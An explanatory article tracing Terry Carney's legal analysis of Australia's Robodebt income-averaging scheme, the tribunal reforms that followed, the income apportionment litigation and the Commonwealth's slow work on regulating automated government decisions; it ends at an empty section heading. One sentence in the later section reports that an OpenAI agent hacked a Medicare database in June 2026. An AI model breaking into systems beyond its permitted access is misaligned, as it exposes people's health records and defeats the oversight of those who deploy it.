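# Terry Carney on the rule of law and accountability for government automation after Robodebt

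## How Robodebt escaped legal control, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income across fortnights. It started as a pilot in 2015, moved to an online platform in 2016 and lasted until November 2019, when the government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The scheme had no basis in law. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, began examining it in August 2022 and published its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, in July 2023.

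Terry Carney is an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney who specialises in social security. He was also a part-time member of the federal tribunal that reviews welfare decisions for almost forty years, and in 2017 he ruled against Robodebt five times. He thought the scheme's error was simple. Much of his writing since then deals with the harder problem of how the error survived for more than four years despite a specialist tribunal, an ombudsman, parliamentary committees and courts.

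### How averaging produced debts

Working-age payments such as Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, depend on what a person earns in each separate fortnight. Centrelink, the agency that pays them, asks recipients to report those earnings. The Australian Taxation Office instead records the total an employer paid and the period the payment covered. According to *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (Carney, 2018), Centrelink used to investigate about seven per cent of the roughly 300,000 mismatches between the two records each year. Staff obtained pay slips or bank records to find out what the person had actually earned.

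Under Robodebt, the department stopped doing that investigation. The system divided the tax office total evenly across the fortnights in the period, recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount in each one, and sent the person a request to explain the gap. The department raised a debt against anyone who did not reply or whose explanation it rejected. It expected to make about 783,000 such interventions in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the manual process, and the government projected that it would recover $2.1 billion over four years.

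In a simplified example, a person earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings, and reports all of this correctly. The year's income is $13,000. Averaging divides it by 26 and assigns $500 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150 a fortnight, an income of $500 reduces it by half of $350, or $175. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $175 = $2,275, although the person was not overpaid at all.

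The example assumes that the tax record shows the job as lasting all year. Carney pointed out that the records often covered a much longer period than the person had worked, and that some start and end dates were unreliable. The example also leaves out the "working credits" that reduce the effect of occasional earnings, which averaging ignored too. The department also charged a 10 per cent "recovery fee", another $227.50 in this example, on the assumption that the recipient was at fault. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report described similar real cases. One man's debt fell from $3,777.43 to nothing once someone checked his actual earnings, and one woman's fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

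Averaging gives the right answer only when income never varies. The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had incomes that stable, according to *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026), the published version of his December 2025 lecture.

Carney's early articles call Robodebt's method "machine learning", but it used simple arithmetic and did not require artificial intelligence. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he treats Robodebt as automated decision-making (ADM), the use of a computer system to make a government decision or effectively to replace the human judgement in it. Robodebt fell into that class because the system issued the debts without a human decision-maker.

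### Three legal errors

Carney found three errors of law in the scheme. The most basic was using average income where the Social Security Act required actual income. The Act sets the payment rate fortnight by fortnight and has no provision for a notional income. In *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), an article for a public law blog, Carney compared the method to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the year's total by 26.

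Carney argues that the scheme also reversed the onus of proof, in a practical rather than a formal sense. In *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), the Full Federal Court held that neither side in a social security case bears a formal onus of proving the facts; the decision-maker has to be satisfied of them. If the facts stay uncertain, the legislation determines which side loses. A debt exists only where a section of the Act creates one, and the relevant section requires a difference between what the person received and what the person was entitled to. If Centrelink cannot establish that difference, there is no debt. The agency therefore carries a "practical onus", and a recipient's failure to find a seven-year-old pay slip does not meet it. Until late 2016, Centrelink's own website advised people to keep pay slips for only six months.

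One possible answer was the data-matching legislation, which lets Centrelink act to recover an overpayment after giving written notice and 28 days to respond. Carney found that it creates a new debt only for money overpaid during those 28 days. It does not change the ordinary rules for debts from earlier years.

Carney's remaining objection concerned the standard of proof. Under the High Court's decision in *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a serious allegation needs stronger evidence, and Justice Dixon warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Carney thought an alleged debt was plainly serious enough for this to apply, because it carried stigma and affected a person's credit. Robodebt relied on averaged income, which was an indirect and inexact way to infer what a person had earned.

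Carney accepted that some people had probably been overpaid, usually by less than the notice claimed, and he saw nothing wrong with using a mismatch as a reason to ask questions. In 2018 he preferred that the tribunal set the averaged debt aside and send the case back, with a direction to calculate any overpayment from actual fortnightly earnings.

The department had reason to expect this analysis, because its in-house lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the pilot, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. Justice Emilios Kyrou, then president of the tribunal on which Carney had sat, recounted this advice in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024).

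### Rulings that nobody could read

Australians can contest a federal government decision in two main ways. In merits review, a tribunal reconsiders the decision and can replace it with the correct or preferable one. In judicial review, a court examines only whether the decision was lawful. Merits review is cheaper and less formal, and Australia relies on it more than other countries do.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) was the federal merits review body during Robodebt, and welfare cases could pass through two of its tiers. After an internal review by the department, a recipient could apply to the first tier. It sat in private, usually with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then seek a fresh review at the second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its reasons.

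Carney gave his first Robodebt ruling at the first tier in March 2017. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for Centrelink after the 2022 change of government, dated it to 8 March in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a parliamentary transcript. Before deciding, Carney used a statutory power to require the department to answer questions of law, and invited it to the hearing, which it did not attend. Kyrou notes that in its written submissions the department did not answer two of Carney's questions or address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a legal debt. He gave four more rulings that year.

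The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and it responded the same way to every other adverse first-tier ruling. Shorten said in *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt* that Carney had identified 210 such rulings over three years. By December 2023, Carney had put the number at 220 in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023). The Royal Commission counted 431 between 2016 and 2022. Its count covers more years and includes cases where the tribunal found the calculation unproven without calling averaging unlawful.

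American lawyers call this "administrative non-acquiescence", meaning that an agency accepts its defeat in one case but continues to apply the defeated policy in all the others. It worked because the tribunal's first tier was secret. A recipient who received a debt notice in 2018 had no way to learn that the tribunal had already wiped out identical debts, and one tribunal member did not necessarily know what another had decided. Carney wrote for the policy blog Austaxpolicy that the only case to reach the second tier by 2018 was brought by a recipient, after Centrelink had already accepted that it needed the actual fortnightly figures.

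In 2018 Carney could only infer that the silence was deliberate. The Robodebt Royal Commission later obtained documents that support this inference. In May 2018 a departmental recommendation opposed one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach. Officials were also counting the adverse rulings. The Commission's exhibits include an email about a third one, with "now there's a fourth!" added to the subject line. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), one official wrote that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unappealed would open "Pandora's box". But inattention seems to have existed alongside deliberate avoidance. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, told the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official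 never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The department reasoned that it could continue averaging because the tribunal had not rejected the method uniformly. In about 114 decisions, tribunal members had accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. But Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, found that those decisions had not considered the relevant legal provisions, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. If the department really believed that the law was unsettled, it had a right to appeal any of its losses to the tribunal's second tier to settle the point.

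Its silence also breached the government's duty to be a "model litigant", which requires it to conduct legal disputes fairly and not use its size to wear people down. Australia's High Court called that duty elementary as early as 1912. The Royal Commission found that, in later cases, the department should have told the tribunal about Carney's ruling. Carney complained more broadly that, as a tribunal member, he had watched Centrelink defend averaged debts without ever mentioning their legal basis.

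### The "Seven Veils" argument

The tribunal was only one of the checks that failed. Carney set out the full list in his "Seven Veils" article, *Robo-debt illegality* (2019), and the legal blog barnoldlaw (2018) reproduced it when the article first appeared online. Paraphrased, his seven failures are these:

1. No standards prevented the government from rushing the design and introduction of "smart" decision-making systems.
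2. Accountability agencies such as the Ombudsman and the Audit Office were not diligent enough.
3. Centrelink lacked ethical standards of administration and did not comply with model litigant rules.
4. First-tier tribunal review was not transparent, so an agency could game it by ignoring rulings or choosing not to contest them.
5. Legal aid bodies and community legal centres lacked the independence and secure funding to expose the illegality, while Centrelink thwarted challenges by settling potential test cases.
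6. Pro bono lawyers and civil society groups lacked the capacity to run test cases or campaigns in their place.
7. Politicians, the public and parts of the media tolerated breaches of the rule of law when the victims were on welfare.

Carney was hardest on the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government agencies. He wrote that the 2017 report was good on administration, but that the Ombudsman never properly pressed the question of whether the debts were lawful, an omission he called "unforgivable". Later evidence shifts some of the blame to the department, which had withheld key documents from the investigation, including the 2014 legal advice, as Justinian's *Australia's kakistocracy* describes. Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal foundation hidden, in the preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Even so,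 an ombudsman can ask for a program's legal basis and publish the fact that it got no answer. Carney proposed roughly this as a standing obligation.

A Senate committee came closer when it recommended that the department go back to calculating debts from actual fortnightly earnings. But the committee presented this as a reform, although on Carney's reading the law already required it. He attributed this mistake to witnesses who knew general legal principles but not the details of social security legislation.

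Robodebt stayed out of the courts for so long partly because judges generally expect people to use up their rights of administrative review before going to court. Most people who took a Robodebt case as far as the first tier won there, so they had nothing left to litigate. The much larger group who never applied had not used up their rights. Welfare rights centres understood the law best, but they feared losing the public funding that paid for their casework. Carney found the result galling because the High Court had quickly struck down a comparable illegality in unemployment benefits in *Green v Daniels* (1977), before any of the modern review system was operating.

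A court or tribunal also needs a live decision to review, so the government could prevent a ruling by dropping the debt. Madeleine Masterton, a Robodebt recipient, brought the first Federal Court test case in February 2019. In May, as the hearing approached, the government wiped her debt, and the case ended without a ruling on the scheme.

### Carney's departure from the tribunal

By then Carney had been off the tribunal for well over a year. In September 2017 he learned by email that the government was not renewing his appointment. According to Crikey, nobody gave him a reason, and Andrea Treble, another member who had found flaws in Centrelink's calculations that March, was also gone by September. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Document library* lists a draft media release of 11 September 2017 announcing tribunal appointments "incl. Prof Carney's", which suggests that someone had at least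 prepared for his reappointment.

Crikey wrote that Carney "was made to pay" for his ruling. At the Royal Commission, Holmes heard evidence about Carney and several others who had lost or changed positions after raising concerns, but she concluded that there was not enough to infer that this was "part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the Scheme". The timing is suspicious, but no published evidence establishes the cause.

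Carney told the inquiry in January 2023 that he had been sceptical of the scheme from the "get-go" and that its central method lacked "simple mathematics" (ABC News, 2023). He later told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased" to have lost the post. If he had stayed, he would probably not have resigned to speak publicly until March or April 2018, when his articles came out.

The Royal Commission found that Carney's 2018 journal article, together with another adverse tribunal ruling, prompted the Department of Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. In a draft of August 2018, the firm advised that averaging was impermissible. The department neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it, and the debts continued for another fifteen months.

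### Amato and the settlements

In *Amato v Commonwealth*, the case that ended the practice, the government again reduced the debt to zero before the hearing, as it had in Masterton's case. But the court still had a live dispute, because the government had already collected money from Deanna Amato and refused to pay interest on it. On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders treating the debt decision as legally "irrational" because no probative evidence supported it. Carney had held substantially the same thing in March 2017.

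By Carney's figures, Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. IPAA Queensland, a professional body for public administrators, reports in *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) that the government repaid about $746 million to 381,000 people.

Compensation took longer. The Commonwealth settled a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, in November 2020, and the Federal Court approved the terms in June 2021, according to a timeline from the law firm Gordon Legal that North Coast Voices reposted. Justice Murphy, who heard the case, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". Evidence from the Royal Commission then led to an appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a further settlement costing $548.5 million, of which $475 million was compensation.

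The Federal Court approved that second settlement on 23 June 2026. It is the largest in an Australian class action and takes the cost of Robodebt to more than $2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported in September that about 125,000 people stand to receive payments. That month Parliament passed a bill (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026) to stop the compensation from counting as income and reducing anyone's benefit.

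## Rebuilding the review tribunal, 2023 to 2026

The Royal Commission concluded that secrecy at the AAT's first tier had allowed the department to ignore the rulings against Robodebt. As Kyrou recounts the findings, even the department's Secretary was not told about those rulings, despite having a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account.

Recommendation 20.4 therefore asked the AAT's successor to publish first-tier social security decisions that reached significant conclusions of law or had implications for policy. Recommendation 20.5 asked the government to bring back the Administrative Review Council (ARC) "or a body with similar membership and similar functions" (Hamilton 2023). The ARC had monitored the federal administrative law system until the government cut its funding in the 2015–16 budget. The Commission thought a working ARC could have tracked the first-tier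 rulings, inquired into the department's conduct and reported to the Attorney-General.

The government had other reasons to abolish the AAT. Le May reports in *New Administrative Review Tribunal begins work after beleaguered, ‘Liberal stacked’ AAT scrapped* that Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus argued the tribunal had lost public trust because the previous government had "stacked" it without selecting members on merit. Carney, writing in the *Law Society Journal* before the AAT's replacement opened, called its end "inevitable". He blamed the stacking, funding too low for members to keep up with their cases, and how easily the government had kept the Robodebt rulings from the public. The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced the AAT on 14 October 2024.

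### Appointments and independence

The government can now appoint someone to the tribunal only after an advertised, merit-based process has found that person suitable. The AAT's legislation never had such a rule. Kyrou (2025), writing as president of the new tribunal, described this and several related changes in *Changing attitudes to independence of Australian tribunals*. Parliament wrote the word "independent" into the tribunal's statutory objective. Members now swear to do right "without fear or favour", in almost the same words as Federal Court judges, whereas the AAT's oath focused on loyalty to the monarch. The president must be a Federal Court judge, as at the AAT, and the government defended this requirement as a way to reinforce independence.

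Australian governments once cared much less about tribunal independence. When the first social security appeals tribunals began work in 1975, one of each tribunal's three members was an officer seconded from the department whose decisions it reviewed. The tribunals could recommend changing a decision but could not change it themselves.

Kyrou defines a tribunal as independent only if its members cannot suffer any adverse consequence for deciding against the government. An advertised selection process probably does more to keep out unqualified political allies than to protect sitting members, who still need the government's approval to stay on, as Carney did in 2017.

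### From one ruling to a general correction

The tribunal must publish a decision and its reasons if the President considers that the decision reaches a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. It may publish any other decision, and it can remove names and other private details. The government expected publication to build public confidence and lead agencies to act consistently with the tribunal's rulings. Centrelink still does not normally take part in first-tier hearings, which remain private. The tribunal can now order it to attend, whereas under the old rules Carney could only invite it.

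The Guidance and Appeals Panel deals with questions that are likely to recur. It has two or three members, including the President or a deputy president. The President can send it a new application that raises "an issue of significance to administrative decision-making", if that is in the interests of justice. After an ordinary ruling, a party can ask the President to refer the case because it raises such an issue, or because the ruling may contain an error that affected the result. The panel hears the case afresh and can consider new evidence, and the agency must take part. Its rulings on significant issues normally become "Tribunal guidance decisions". Other members, apart from judges, must consider a guidance decision when they think their case raises similar facts or issues, but they need not follow it.

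The President must also report systemic issues, meaning errors that affect many decisions of the same kind. The deputy president leading each of the tribunal's eight areas of work looks for such errors in the caseload and reports them to the President. The President must then inform the relevant ministers and agencies, and the ARC. When the President refers an issue to an agency, the agency has three months to report to the ARC on what it has done. The tribunal's annual report to Parliament must summarise the referrals.

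In a March 2024 speech, Kyrou considered how this design would have handled Robodebt. He thought Carney's ruling of March 2017 would soon have reached the President. Registry staff would have found the next case about averaging, the President would have sent it to the panel, and the department would have had to appear. The tribunal would then have published the result. Kyrou conceded the department could still have avoided a ruling by settling that case on terms that suited the applicant, but the President could meanwhile have alerted ministers and asked the ARC to investigate. He was "confident" that the measures together would stop another Robodebt.

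He also expected that an agency would in effect have to comply with a panel ruling unless it appealed to the Federal Court. That goes further than the rule on guidance decisions, which applies to tribunal members. Much depends on how departments respond, and Carney has little confidence in them. He describes a long-standing culture in which social security officials treated tribunal rulings as inconsistent and as relevant only to the facts of each case. In 2026 the ARC finalised a statement on how agencies should implement court and tribunal decisions, which he expects to help.

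### Carney's verdict on individual review

In December 2023, after the government accepted most of the Royal Commission's recommendations, Carney wrote that its response would "guarantee" that another Robodebt could not occur. By his December 2025 lecture, he was less hopeful. He thought the reforms had rebuilt the avenues for individual grievances "to a high standard", but that systemic errors still lacked an adequate remedy.

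In his 2026 article, Carney also has reservations about individual review. A welfare recipient cannot go straight to the tribunal, because the law first requires an internal review by an authorised officer of the department. The department allows 49 days for this, but some reviews take much longer. During Robodebt, the department also required the original decision-maker to reconsider the case before the internal review, though no law did. In about 2022 it replaced this step with an "explanation" from a subject-matter expert. Carney suspects that exhausted applicants will mistake the explanation for another compulsory stage and give up.

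He also regrets the loss of public hearings. The AAT heard second-tier social security cases in public. The ART still offers a second tier as of right in these cases but hears them in private, so the public relies on the tribunal to publish the important decisions. According to Carney's figures, the ART had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions, from both tiers, by the end of July. That is roughly one in 42. Most welfare cases depend on their own facts, so the low share does not prove that the tribunal is withholding important rulings, but outsiders cannot check which ones it left out.

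Carney's other concern is that the ART will come to resemble a court. A welfare tribunal has to decide large numbers of cases quickly, find out the facts for itself and ask which decision is preferable as well as which is legally correct. He cites the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever, who reviewed evidence that British social security tribunals were drifting towards court procedure. Lady Hale, the former head of the UK Supreme Court, shares the concern. Carney fears that the ART could move in the same direction because it has a higher proportion of legally qualified members than the AAT had, but he thinks it is too early to tell.

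Kyrou thinks the tribunal's resemblance to courts helps make it independent. He argues that applicants already feel wronged by a department, that many are vulnerable and have no lawyer, and that they want someone independent of the department to decide. He suggests that courts reconsider the traditional idea that a review tribunal "steps into the shoes" of the original official, because it makes the tribunal sound like another part of the bureaucracy. Carney uses the same image to explain merits review.

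The two positions are compatible up to a point. Kyrou accepts that the ART is not a court, and a tribunal can be independent of a department without holding formal hearings. The practical question is whether people without lawyers find the ART harder to use than the AAT. In *Administrative Review Tribunal one year on*, Neilson (2025) reported after a speech by Kyrou that the ART had proved more accessible, efficient and transparent than the AAT, though with some obstacles. Evidence from applicants would be a better test than Kyrou's own review as president.

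### One debt in 2,000

Most people with a Robodebt debt never reached the tribunal. Carney calculates that the AAT reviewed only about one debt in 2,000, which is roughly 400 of the 794,000.

He took the total number of false debts from the class action. The number of tribunal cases was harder to find because the department had not labelled them as Robodebt cases. Someone had to search the debt files by hand for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Few people on benefits have earnings that stable, so such a run suggested that the department had averaged the income. The Robodebt Royal Commission included tables of the cases found this way among its exhibits in January 2023.

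The Commission's other figures give a similar result. They include 431 rulings that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, a total of about 545, or one for roughly every 1,500 debts. Those rulings run to 2022, and in some of them averaging accounted for only part of the debt, so the two counts need not match. The rate per person is somewhat higher than the rate per debt because some people had more than one debt. None of these adjustments changes the result much.

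A more serious limit of the figure is that internal reviews could not feasibly be traced in the same way, so nobody knows how many people asked for one, how many lost, or how many gave up after losing. Someone whose debt disappeared at internal review had no reason to go to the tribunal. The calculation therefore shows how rarely the tribunal saw these debts, but not how many people went without a remedy or why. Robodebt may also have been an extreme case, because it pushed people towards a website and the department at one stage deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its notices.

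Carney combines the figure with the speed of automation. Staff had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the automated system raised 20,000 a week at its peak. At that pace, a department could raise another 260,000 debts in the three months an agency now has to respond to a referral. Carney compares relying on individual appeals to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with "a child's pop gun".

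This argument is strong on redress. If almost nobody appeals, successful appeals will not repay everyone else unless the department applies the result to them too. It is weaker on detection, because a single case can expose an unlawful method. Carney gave his first ruling about six months after the online system started, but nobody was then required to act on it. The new referral duty addresses that failure.

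A specialist could recognise income averaging as an error from one file, but other errors are harder for the tribunal to see. Carney notes that the Targeted Compliance Framework, the partly automated system that suspends or cancels unemployment payments, operated unlawfully from April 2022, and that the ART neither detected nor referred the problem.

### The income apportionment case

The ART's first systemic referral concerned a much older mistake. Employers' pay periods often overlap two of Centrelink's payment fortnights. The law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. But pay slips commonly did not show which days the person had worked, so Centrelink spread the pay across the period, a method known as income apportionment.

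Suppose a pay slip shows $700 for 14 days, ten of them in one Centrelink fortnight and four in the next. Apportionment assigns $500 to the first fortnight and $200 to the second. If the person worked only during the first ten days, the full $700 belongs in the first fortnight. Such errors could leave people overpaid or underpaid.

The method resembled Robodebt's averaging but usually covered a much shorter period. Carney dates it from 2004 to 2020 and considers it an unintentional, unnoticed mistake. In the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, the government traced the practice back to the early 1990s and called it "a genuine misinterpretation of the law". It put the median affected debt at $330 and the average age of the debts at 19 years. Centrelink had calculated debts this way for up to three million people, according to Victoria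 Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the lawfulness of apportionment in August 2023. A year later, an AAT panel that included Kyrou ruled against the practice, and the department suspended recovery of the affected debts. In December 2024, when the ART was two months old, Kyrou referred this known problem to the ARC as his first notice of a systemic issue. Carney thinks the tribunal passed this test "with flying colours", but the ARC declined to hold an inquiry on 31 March 2025.

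The Full Federal Court confirmed in July 2025 that apportionment had been unlawful, though for different reasons. It also found that a 2020 amendment had happened to validate the practice from then on. Parliament then passed an Act validating past decisions that would have been invalid merely because Centrelink had used apportionment (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The Act covers employment income from 1 July 1991 to 6 December 2020, and according to Carney it expressly exempts Robodebt victims.

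People can apply for up to $600 for each eligible debt raised before 5 December 2025, according to the Department of Social Services (2026). Carney puts the cost of the whole solution at $286 million and calls the compensation "arbitrary", but he accepts that the government could not work out the correct amount for everyone. Most pay slips gave only a total, and Centrelink had chosen not to use its power to demand daily figures from employers. Under another rule, people who question their rate of payment more than 13 weeks after learning of it can have it corrected only for the future.

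The government could instead have waived all the debts. The department rejected this as unfair to other debtors. The Ombudsman considered that a weak reason, because the overpayments were entirely the government's fault, and Carney agreed. He still prefers Australia's response to Britain's. When a similar problem arose in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, the British government decided the system would cost too much to rebuild and left it unchanged.

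Matthew Chaplin, a former youth allowance recipient who had worked casually at a grocery store, took the dispute to the High Court of Australia. *Before the High Court* (2026), a preview in the Sydney Law Review, says one issue was whether the department could fall back on the fortnight in which he received his pay. The court unanimously dismissed his appeal on 17 June 2026 in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). Australasian Lawyer's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (2026) explains that if a decision-maker cannot determine when someone earned income, the income counts in the fortnight in which the decision-maker is satisfied that the person received it.

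The Department of Social Services announced that the Court had accepted its reading of the law. Five days after the judgment, Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) still described apportionment as unauthorised and the resulting debts as unlawful. The two positions are compatible because, under the Court's rule, pay is counted in one fortnight rather than spread across two.

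The decision weakens one of Carney's reasons for thinking Centrelink could not recalculate the old debts. If the date of payment is enough when the dates of work are missing, the department does not need a daily record. It would still need to know when each employer paid, often for work done two decades ago, and the validating Act has removed most of the legal pressure to find out.

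## The Commonwealth's response on regulating automated decisions, 2023 to 2026

The tribunal reforms deal with correcting decisions after a department has made them. The Robodebt Royal Commission also made two recommendations calling for rules on the computer systems that make such decisions.

In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission wrote that the Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that departmental websites disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works. It also recommended that departments make their algorithms and business rules (the instructions that turn a law into steps a program can follow) available to independent experts.

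In Recommendation 17.2, the Robodebt Royal Commission said the Commonwealth "should consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing body", with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine each system's technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

In both recommendations, the Commission asked the Commonwealth only to "consider" acting, so a government could comply with the wording by considering a new law and rejecting it. The standards on review, explanation and scrutiny are firmer, because the Commission wanted them wherever automation is used.

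### The November 2023 response

The government agreed, or agreed in principle, to all 56 recommendations, according to the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government also funded the Attorney-General's Department to develop a legal framework for automated decisions. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 as "Accept". The government used the weaker "Accept in principle" for other recommendations, such as one to circulate full legal advice with budget proposals, because it preferred to circulate summaries.

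The detailed response committed the government to less than the label suggested. The Commission had set firm standards in recommendation 17.1, but the government promised only to consider opportunities for legislation, including on review pathways and transparency. The response did not repeat the Commission's call to make business rules and algorithms available. On recommendation 17.2, the government promised "appropriate oversight" but committed only to considering whether to create or expand a body to provide it. A year later, it listed both recommendations as "Ongoing".

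The government rejected a separate proposal in the Commission's closing observations to repeal the freedom of information exemption for cabinet documents. A future government can therefore still withhold the papers that show what ministers knew when they approved a scheme like Robodebt.

### What the Attorney-General's Department proposed

The Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation on 13 November 2024. Its paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), counted 46 Acts that already authorised automated decisions. One of the oldest provisions, added to social security law in 2001, lets the responsible department's Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Parliament had added these provisions one at a time, so some only authorised automation while others included safeguards.

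The department suggested safeguards for each stage of a system's life. Before starting a system, an agency might have to assess its legal, privacy and human rights risks. While the system was running, the agency might have to audit it and update it when the law changed. For individual decisions, the options included referring difficult cases to an officer and letting officers replace a computer's wrong decision with their own. The department also considered limiting computers to favourable decisions in sensitive areas. It doubted that this would help where the law left no discretion, because a human would reach the same result more slowly.

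One option would have required the official in charge of a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rested on information an officer could lawfully have used. This would have directly addressed Robodebt's central error, because the official in charge would have had to check whether income averaging was lawful.

The department was more cautious about publishing business rules. It warned that people could use the complete rules to design fraudulent claims, and that publication could create cyber security risks or expose suppliers' trade secrets. It suggested that agencies might publish simplified rules or case studies, and might be exempt from safeguards where disclosure would affect national security or reveal commercially valuable information. The Commission had included no such exceptions in recommendation 17.1.

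Carney thinks the paper was an inadequate basis for lasting reform, mainly because it neglected monitoring and enforcement. The department raised the possibility of regular internal and external audits, but it deferred the body proposed in recommendation 17.2, saying the new framework would first inform the government's thinking about it.

The consultation closed on 15 January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department had spoken with 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions, including one co-written by Carney, and 20 responses to a short survey. It published a summary in August 2025. The department said on its consultation page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), that it would use the feedback to implement recommendation 17.1, but it gave no date.

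### AI policy moves ahead without the framework

After its re-election in May 2025, the government put more weight on productivity, which Carney thinks significantly affected the pace and direction of reform. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on "mandatory guardrails", a set of proposed legal duties for high-risk AI. The Attorney-General's Department had designed its own options to fit closely with those guardrails. In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the idea of a stand-alone AI law and relied mainly on existing legislation.

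A revised policy on the government's own use of AI took effect the same month. According to the summary in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), by independent MP Kate Chaney, agencies must keep an internal register of their AI uses, name an official accountable for each one, assess its impact beforehand and have a process for reporting incidents. These rules are mandatory for agencies but have no statutory basis. They also exclude automation that does not use AI, which is most government automation, so they would not have covered Robodebt.

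Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, published a statement on its use of automation and AI in February 2025 and a strategy in May. Carney calls their goals commendable but thinks they understate how hard it is to find out where the government uses automation. In research published in January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, found evidence of that difficulty when it checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none of the 23 published guidelines or policies on its use.

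### The July 2026 promise

In July 2026 the government announced five AI safety priorities (Carolino 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). One was a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, which the Attorney-General would lead. The other four concerned consumer protection, workplace safety, personal data and the design of AI products.

Carney writes that automation was among the last areas of reform the government tackled in its first term, and that it did not return to the subject until July 2026. His complaint is fair, because the July announcement contained little new. The Attorney-General's Department had already said in November 2024 that it was leading the same framework.

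In September 2026 a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was taking longer because it was still consulting to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The 2024 consultation paper gives more reasons for caution. Computers can apply complicated and frequently amended laws more consistently than staff under pressure, and most government systems follow simple rules. One framework would have to suit airport passport gates as well as welfare payments, and overly broad duties could burden agencies without helping anyone. These are good reasons to draft carefully, but they do not explain why the government had published no draft almost two years after submissions closed.

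The government did more on other AI rules late in the year. In November it proposed an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare database in June (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*; iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). It also plans to legislate national AI standards in early 2027, according to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*. The first proposals for those standards cover large data centres and the training of the most advanced AI models, so they would not apply to a welfare program that uses ordinary arithmetic.

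### The privacy disclosure duty

From 10 December 2026, a general rule in the Privacy Act will require an organisation to state in its privacy policy if it has arranged for a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals. The policy must also describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The rule covers ordinary software as well as AI, according to the law firm HopgoodGanim's *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. Neely adds that, under the OAIC's guidance, a decision is still covered even if a person reviews the program's output.

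Unlike the government's AI policy, this duty would have applied to Robodebt, but it would have done little for someone with a debt notice. A privacy policy discloses only in general terms that an agency automates some decisions, so a person reading it would not learn that a computer had calculated their own debt, or how.

The government has agreed to create a right to ask for meaningful information about how an automated decision was made. In 2024 it deferred that right to later privacy reforms and the work on the automation framework. Rowland released draft privacy legislation in August 2026, but her announcement, *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026), does not mention the right.

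### Aged care and disability support

While the framework was pending, the government expanded automation in two services where individual circumstances matter a great deal.

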